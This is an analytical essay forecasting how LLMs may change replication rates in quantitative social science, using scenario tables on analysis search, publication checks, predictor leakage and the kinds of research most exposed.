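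In *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*, the organisers say they want to see Brier scores consistently below 0.20 for automated prediction to be a workable way of evaluating research. A predictor would score about 0.20 if it split findings into two equal groups with replication rates of 72% and 28%, and gave each finding its group's rate as its probability. In the third round, the gap was smaller even between the top-rated and bottom-rated fifths of findings, which replicated at rates of 61% and 29%.

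The third round used claims about health behaviour from a different replication project. The programs still ranked findings fairly well, but their probabilities were less accurate, particularly for the claims they were most confident about. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* suggests that the teams had anchored on the earlier replication rates, which were almost ten percentage points higher. With only 41 claims, much of that difference could be chance. But a predictor that may be off by five or ten points on a new set of papers can't reliably show whether LLMs have changed the replication rate by that amount.

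### When the model has already read the answer

Asking a current LLM whether ego depletion replicates will probably produce a "no", because its training data includes reports of the 2016 multi-lab replication. This is *leakage*, in which the model appears to predict an outcome that was already in its training data. The leakage in data analysis discussed earlier has the same cause but is a different problem, in which knowledge of a dataset shapes the hypothesis.

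Even partial leakage can make a weak predictor look good. Suppose an LLM has memorized the outcomes of 40% of the replications in a test and is right 60% of the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy will be 76%, about the same as that of SCORE's experts, but it will be only 60% on papers published last month, because the LLM has no replication outcomes to recall for them.

The competition's first two rounds avoided this because SCORE had not yet published the outcomes when teams made their predictions. The outcomes have been public since April 2026, so SCORE is not a clean test for models trained after that.

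Testing a model only on papers published after its training data ends reduces the risk that it has memorised the results, but doesn't remove it, because social scientists often circulate drafts for a year or more before publication. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) tested a version of GPT-4o whose training data ended in October 2023, and found that it predicted the results of experiments published in 2024 better than those from any earlier year. This is some evidence against memorisation, though the model may have read some of the 2024 papers as drafts.

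*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) tested whether LLMs could forecast which late-stage cancer trials would be completed. The models recognised most of the trials and recalled many of the outcomes, and choosing trials by the date their results appeared did not rule this out. On outcomes that actually came after training, the best model still had an AUC of about 0.72. LLMs can therefore have some forecasting skill, but predicting whether a trial will finish is different from predicting whether its finding will replicate.

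LLMs can also try to predict whether a study will replicate by simulating its participants. In a 2025 experiment, GPT-4o and three smaller models played the participants in 14 behavioural studies, nine of which had replicated, and the researchers checked whether the simulated answers showed the original effect. The best model had an F1 score of 77%, slightly below the 78% it would have scored by predicting that all 14 studies would replicate. (F1 combines the share of successful replications that a predictor identifies with the share of its positive predictions that are right.) Leakage could also have inflated the models' scores, since all the replications had already taken place.

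### A predictor trained on papers that people wrote

Predictors that rely on wording have another problem now that LLMs help write most papers in some fields. *The Language of Non Replicable Research* found that a paper's text helps predict whether it will replicate, even after accounting for many facts about the study, its authors and its statistics. Authors may write more hesitantly when they doubt a result, or oversell it when the evidence is thin. Some of these clues will disappear if an LLM rewrites the paper, and good prose has already stopped being a sign of careful work.

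Authors could also remove the traces deliberately. Uzzi suggested in 2023 that researchers run a draft through the predictor before submitting it and rethink the study if it scored low. An author can now have an LLM reword the paper until the score goes up, without changing the data.

A small loss of accuracy could hide a large change in the replication rate. Suppose a predictor is right 73% of the time, both for findings that would replicate and for those that wouldn't. If the true replication rate is 58%, it predicts that 54% of papers will replicate. If the true rate falls to 48%, it predicts 49%, and a forecaster who knows the predictor's accuracy can calculate the ten-point fall. But if polishing also raises the share of non-replicable findings that the predictor wrongly passes from 27% to 36%, it will predict 54% again, and the forecaster will see no change.

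Wording is less likely to skew predictors that use p-values and sample sizes, but these predictors also depend on patterns from older research. A p-value of 0.001 is weaker evidence when an agent ran a hundred analyses than when an author ran two or three. A sample of 50,000 used to suggest an expensive, careful study, but it may now come from a downloaded public survey.

### What prediction is good for

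No current predictor can replace replication. Human experts have the best record, with about three in four predictions correct, but their forecasts concerned papers from before LLMs. The programs are improving but have not consistently beaten chance by a useful margin. Brian Nosek, who leads the Center for Open Science, told the Times in April that AI is "picking up some kind of signal" but would have to become much more accurate to be used on its own.

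Weakly predictive forecasts can still help a funder decide which findings to test. They can also reduce the number of replications needed to estimate a replication rate, if a project has forecasts for a large sample of papers and replicates a random subset. The project can use the replications to correct for the forecasts' average error, and the forecasts to partly adjust for chance differences between the subset and the full sample. If the forecasts and outcomes have a correlation of r, the project needs about 1 − r² times as many replications as it would need for an equally precise estimate without forecasts.

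Detecting a five-point change takes nearly 1,600 replications per sample. Using forecasts would reduce that to about 1,060 if they correlated with replication outcomes at 0.58, as in the pooled market studies, or to about 1,300 at 0.43, as for the 28 classic findings. Replication Markets planned to award around $200,000 in prizes for forecasts on 3,000 papers, or $67 per paper, whereas paying the participants in one replication of the puzzle study would cost $4,200. But the saving depends on how accurately forecasts predict replication for papers written with LLMs, and researchers can only find that out by replicating some of those papers.

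## A worked projection to the early 2030s

At SCORE's pace, a replication project on papers from 2030 to 2032 would report in about 2040. To allow an earlier check, this projection covers quantitative social science papers published in 2027 and 2028, which researchers could test on new data by the early 2030s. The rest of the definition stays the same, including the requirement that replications have 90% power to detect half the original effect.

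No published source offers a forecast like this. The figures below are calculations from the publication model, and several of the inputs are guesses.

### Five scenarios

The scenarios start from the version of the model's worked example that matches SCORE, which has 80 true positives, 71 false positives and the equivalent of three independent analyses per study. They change only how much researchers search and how many false positives a check stops before publication.

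| Scenario | True positives | False positives | Replication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 80 | 71 | 49% |
| A quarter of studies search ten analyses | 80 | 104 | 41% |
| All studies search ten analyses | 80 | 201 | 27% |
| Search stays at three, and checks stop half of the false positives | 80 | 36 | 63% |
| All studies search ten analyses, with the same checks | 80 | 100 | 41% |

In the second scenario, averaging 49% and 27% by each group's share of all studies would give 43%. The projected figure is lower because studies that search more also produce more publishable results. They make up a quarter of all studies but supply 38% of the positive findings, so they are overrepresented in a random sample of published papers.

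The second and last scenarios both end at a replication rate of 41%. If a project found that rate in 2032, the rate alone wouldn't show whether a minority had searched heavily and nobody had checked, or everyone had searched heavily and the checks had worked fairly well.

### How good the checks would have to be

If every study moved from three analyses to ten, checks would have to stop 64% of false positives to bring the replication rate back to 49%. The general rule is

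break-even share = 1 − (old false-positive rate / new false-positive rate)

Checks must stop 23% of false positives to offset a move from three analyses to four, and 53% to offset a move from three to seven. These figures don't depend on the share of hypotheses that are true, which nobody knows, and they hardly depend on statistical power if it is high. At 10% power, however, extra searching finds true effects almost as fast as false ones, so checks need to stop only about 15% to offset a move from three analyses to ten.

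These figures are for checks that never stop a true finding. If the checks stop a tenth of true findings, the break-even share for the move to ten analyses rises from 64% to 68%.

A single honest analysis of each hypothesis produces 25 false positives by chance, and these would remain even if a check undid all the searching. Searching ten analyses adds another 176, and the checks would have to catch about three quarters of those.

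They would also have to reach most papers. A check that catches 80% of false positives must cover 81% of papers to stop 64% overall. That may be hard even if the check costs almost nothing, because an agent can't test data exclusions that don't show up in the shared files. When Brodeur and colleagues examined *Psychological Science*, raw data and cleaning scripts were each fully available for only 46% of articles.

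Journals may also choose badly which papers to check. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models readers with limited time who can ignore a paper, verify it or trust it. They ignore authors with poor reputations, trust those with very good ones, and verify the papers in between. As writing takes less effort, this middle group shrinks from both sides. It grows again only if the effort of checking falls proportionally faster than the effort of writing. The worry for an established journal is that well-known authors would face less scrutiny just when searching had become easier for them too.

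### Other values for the unknown inputs

The share of true hypotheses and the power of the original studies are both uncertain. Holding search at three analyses to start with, other values give these replication rates:

| True hypotheses | Power of original studies | Nothing changes | A quarter search ten | All search ten | Three, with checks | Ten, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 80% | 49% | 41% | 27% | 63% | 41% |
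| 1 in 12 | 80% | 32% | 25% | 16% | 47% | 26% |
| 1 in 3 | 80% | 67% | 60% | 46% | 77% | 61% |
| 1 in 6 | 40% | 34% | 27% | 17% | 49% | 27% |

The projected replication rates differ widely between rows, but going from three analyses to ten lowers the rate by 16 to 21 points in every row. The change due to LLMs is therefore easier to forecast than the rate itself, at least if three analyses is about right for current practice. If researchers already search exhaustively, the change will be much smaller, and no choice of the other two inputs can correct for not knowing how much they already search.

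### What the formula leaves out

The model assumes a check has a fixed probability of stopping a false positive. In practice, that probability depends on where the false positive came from.

If the ten analyses were independent, 79% of the false positives found by searching them would be significant in only one of the ten. A multiverse analysis would expose nearly all of these. But the analyses use the same data, so a chance difference between two groups can be significant in most of them, and reanalyzing the data won't expose it.

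Checks on the same data also miss findings that arose because information about the data leaked into the hypothesis. Kamitani and Shirakawa point out that only independent verification exposes those findings.

Checks are also weaker when the checker and the author rely on similar models. In the earlier example, the checker caught 80% of the author's errors when their mistakes were independent, but only 40% when their mistakes had a correlation of 0.5. In the scenario where everyone searches ten analyses, those catch rates give replication rates of 61% and 37%, respectively. The first is well above the break-even point and the second is well below it.

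The outcome could be worse if the checker favours findings that match its own answers. Kuhle models a literature where careful papers are right 80% of the time and the rest copy one AI's answer. When the AI is wrong, most papers are still right as long as fewer than 37.5% are copies. If an AI referee then rejects half of the papers that disagree with it, that limit falls to 17%, because the rejected papers include the ones that could correct the mistake. Kuhle proposes letting summaries of the literature draw on unreviewed preprints. That would help readers more than it would improve the replication rate forecast here, which is based on a sample of journal papers.

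Human reviewers could also become scarcer. In the model of *The Verification Bottleneck*, reviewers give more time when they expect it to contribute more to science. Once papers are easy enough to write, weaker submissions take up more of that time, reviewers offer less of it, and the amount of verified knowledge stops growing or falls, even if editors make the best possible decisions. The model's remedies include better screening, better verification tools and submission fees that rise with a paper's scope. The scenarios above assume that human review stays as good as it was for SCORE's papers, which may be optimistic.

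### A central forecast

The projection should start from the adjusted base rate of about 58% rather than SCORE's 49%. Saunders points out in *Half the Building Is Still Standing* that many of the strongest transparency rules came after 2018, which is one reason to expect some gain from reforms. In the model, 58% corresponds to 80 true positives and 46 false positives, or about two independent analyses per study.

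The table applies four effects of LLMs one after another:

| Step | Assumption | True positives | False positives | Replication rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No LLMs | About two analyses per study | 80 | 46 | 58% |
| Easier search | Half of studies rely on an AI analyst and run the equivalent of four | 80 | 69 | 49% |
| Checks before publication | They stop 20% of false and 5% of true findings | 76 | 56 | 53% |
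| Weaker hypotheses | The number of true hypotheses tested falls by a tenth | 68 | 57 | 50% |
| Repeated errors | 2% of findings are false but contain an error that the replication repeats | 68 | 57 | 52% |

All four assumptions are judgements. Nobody has measured how many studies rely on AI for their analysis. The assumed half is close to the share of biomedical Methods sections that showed signs of LLM use at the end of 2025, but that share is a weak guide. Four analyses is the most likely value given the experiments on AI analysts. A much higher number would be hard to reconcile with the finding in *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* that telling agents to look for a confirming result barely changed their estimates, although a determined researcher can push agents harder than one prompt does.

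The 20% for checks is low because journals will take time to adopt them. Agents can already reanalyse most studies when they have the data, as Holtdirk and colleagues found. In *The Shifting Production Function*, Brodeur and Barbarioli envisage piloting their automated reproduction system for three years, then scaling it up in years four to ten. Most papers from 2027 and 2028 would come out too early to benefit.

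The last step raises the replication rate for a bad reason. Over the whole sequence, the share of findings that are true falls from 63% to 55%, a larger drop than in the replication rate.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter. If AI analysts run the equivalent of seven analyses instead of four, the forecast falls to 45%. If they run 1.5, because people mostly accept the agent's first answer, it rises to 63%. If checks stopped half of the false positives, the forecast would be 62%, and with no checks it would be 48%.

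Allowing for these possibilities and for the uncertainty in the 58%, the central forecast is a replication rate of 52%, with about an 80% chance that it falls between 40% and 65%. The central estimate is that LLMs lower the rate by about six points, but anything from a loss of 15 points to a gain of five is plausible. There is about a three in four chance that they lower the rate.

If the result were 52%, LLMs would have cancelled most of the gain from reforms and larger replications. Many people would wrongly conclude that AI had made no difference, because 52% is so close to SCORE's 49%.

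For papers from 2030 to 2032, the central estimate of the replication rate stays at 52%. By then nearly every study might rely on an AI analyst, which lowers the rate, but more journals will run checks, which raises it. If everyone runs the equivalent of four analyses and checks stop 40% of false positives, the two effects roughly cancel. The range should be wider, perhaps 35% to 70%, because both effects could be much larger.

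### Experiments, public datasets and journals that rerun code

The average hides large differences between kinds of research.

| Type of research | Rate without LLMs | Forecast | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments with new participants | 60% | 57% | 45–70% |
| Studies of public datasets | 55% | 45% | 30–60% |
| Papers in journals that rerun authors' code | 54% | 49% | 35–62% |

The third type overlaps with the other two. The first two average 52% if weighted 60:40, roughly the ratio of new to existing data in SCORE's replications.

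Replication rates should fall least for **experiments**. Random assignment leaves an analyst fewer choices, a failed experiment still costs money to repeat, and psychologists have adopted preregistration and larger samples. The main danger is LLM-generated answers in the data. In *Will AI ruin the social sciences — or revolutionize them?*, the journalist Adam reports an estimate by the psychologist Raluca Rilla and colleagues that participants copy up to 45% of their answers to some surveys from an LLM.

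Suppose a replication has a 90% chance of detecting a real effect half as large as the original estimate. If a fifth of the new participants use a chatbot that ignores the experimental treatment, the measured effect shrinks by a fifth and the chance of detecting it falls to 74%. If 45% do, the chance falls to 43%. This applies where the original study had few such participants. If it had as many, its estimate would have been smaller and the replicators would recruit more people. Supervised sessions would solve the problem, but they would make replications slower and more expensive. *AI之于社会科学，是侵蚀还是重塑？* (2026), an article in the Chinese science newspaper 科技日报, reports that Rilla thinks the most important studies may have to return to them.

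**Studies of public datasets** are the most exposed. The political scientist Joshua Tucker, whom Adam interviewed, argues that large general surveys, unlike experiments designed to test one hypothesis, let researchers pick apparent signals out of noise. Preregistration also offers little protection when the author already has the data. If half of these studies ran the equivalent of seven analyses, the replication rate would fall from 55% to 41%. The forecast is a little higher than 41% because some checks will work and because confounded links, like the one between books and school grades, replicate reliably.

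Replicators may also lack enough new data. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, the typical replication with existing data had 84% power to detect an effect three quarters the size of the original, compared with 94.5% for replications that collected new data. A forecast that requires high power will have to leave out claims with too few new survey waves.

LLMs could lower the overall replication rate by changing how much of each kind of research gets done, even if no kind becomes less reliable. If the share of papers using public datasets grew from 40% to 60%, the overall rate would fall from 52% to 50%.

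**Journals that rerun code** are mostly in economics and political science, where reproducibility is already good. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026) reproduced more than 85% of published claims. In their robustness checks, 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction, and the median effect was 99% of the published size.

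The 85% and 72% figures are not forecasts of the replication rate. In SCORE, 46% of the papers from these two fields replicated, although those papers were older than the ones Brodeur and Mikola's team checked. A journal that rejected every estimate that lost significance in a robustness check would reject 28% of them. The replication rate would rise from 54% to 74% if all of those were false, but wouldn't rise at all if they were false no more often than the rest. Robustness and replication were only weakly related in SCORE, which suggests a result towards the lower end. Much of the work in these journals also uses existing data, so their authors can search as easily as anyone.

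### What researchers expect

The only numerical forecasts were made before LLMs. The forecasters that Gordon and colleagues surveyed in 2019 expected the replication rate to rise by 12 percentage points in about eight years. If it kept rising at that pace for another decade, it would reach about 70% for papers from 2027 and 2028, the top of the plausible range for a world without LLMs. Gordon and colleagues thought the forecasters might be expecting reforms to raise the rate. Social Science Space's *Using prediction markets to forecast replication across fields* (2020) notes that people who had taken part in a replication study were less optimistic about the overall rate.

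Among later writers, Briggs comes closest to the forecast here. He expects AI to make it harder to know which claims to trust in the near term, and finds the later effects harder to predict. But he also expects much of the new, cheap research to be good, so part of the problem is finding it. Fa and Culjak are more pessimistic, warning that agents can produce many plausible positive results unless each claim has to survive new experiments.

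Free Systems' *The 100x Research Institution* describes how the same tools could lead to opposite outcomes. In it, a political scientist recounts having Claude redo and extend a paper on voting by mail in under an hour for about ten dollars. The essay argues that non-replicable research would become impossible to publish if every new paper came with proof that an agent had reproduced it from the raw data. That proof would show only that a result is reproducible, since an agent can reproduce a lucky result from the raw data every time. The essay also predicts "p-hacking on steroids" if standards of evidence don't change, and this prediction does concern replicability.

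The statistician Nick Fishman, quoted by 科技日报, thinks AI could fix p-hacking by making it easy to run every reasonable analysis. That could work, but only if authors have to report the results. According to the same article, it is still unclear whether AI-assisted p-hacking is increasing in the social sciences, which is a fair reason to keep the upper end of the range well above 58%.

### Early signs that should move the forecast

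Nobody has to wait for a second SCORE. Several cheaper measurements would change the forecast, some of them by more than ten points.

| Sign | How it would move the forecast |
|---|---|
| Complete AI session logs for a few hundred published papers | The equivalent of two analyses or fewer per paper: up to about 60%. Seven or more: down to about 45%. |
| A trial of AI checkers on papers with known but unpublished replication results | They stop half of the false findings and few true ones, and journals adopt them: up to about 62%. They flag true and false findings equally often: down to about 48%. |
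| Retests of public-dataset findings on new survey waves | Replace the 45% for this type with whatever the retests find. |
| Twenty more replications of randomly chosen psychology experiments | Sixteen successes: experiments up to about 68%. Eight: down to about 49%. |
| The share of preregistered hypotheses with public results | A clear rise: up by a few points. |
| The share of LLM-written answers in online experiments | A continued rise: experiments down, by up to 16 points for true findings if it reaches a fifth of participants. |

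The analysis logs would be the most informative, because the amount of search has the largest effect on the projected replication rate and the weakest evidence behind it. Researchers would need to convert the number of logged analyses into the effective number of independent ones.

The trial of AI checkers has to use unpublished replication results, so that a model can't flag a paper just because the failed replication was in its training data.

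New survey waves will probably provide the first large sample of replications. Retesting a thousand findings from 2027 and 2028 on data from 2029 or 2030 would give a margin of error of about three percentage points. But confounded links will also replicate in the new data, so a high replication rate should raise the forecast more than it raises confidence in the findings.

In the figures for twenty psychology replications, the current forecast of 57% counts as much as about 24 earlier replications, which matches the forecast's range. The figures apply only if success is judged by SCORE's criterion, which is stricter than the one Transparent Replications uses.

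The baseline for null results comes from Weech (2026), in *Research-grade AI*. Of more than 5,000 hypotheses that economists had registered for randomised trials, only 42% had results anyone could find eight to nine years later. If the effort of writing up null results was the main obstacle, LLMs should raise this share among recent trials. If the share doesn't change, the main obstacle was something else, and the forecast should stay the same.

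Replication teams could also test some findings twice, once with the original materials and once with materials they had built themselves without an LLM. If findings replicate noticeably more often with the original materials, shared errors are inflating the replication rate. With a gap of ten points, a measured 52% would correspond to about 42% with independent materials, and the lower figure would be a better guide to how many of the findings are true.
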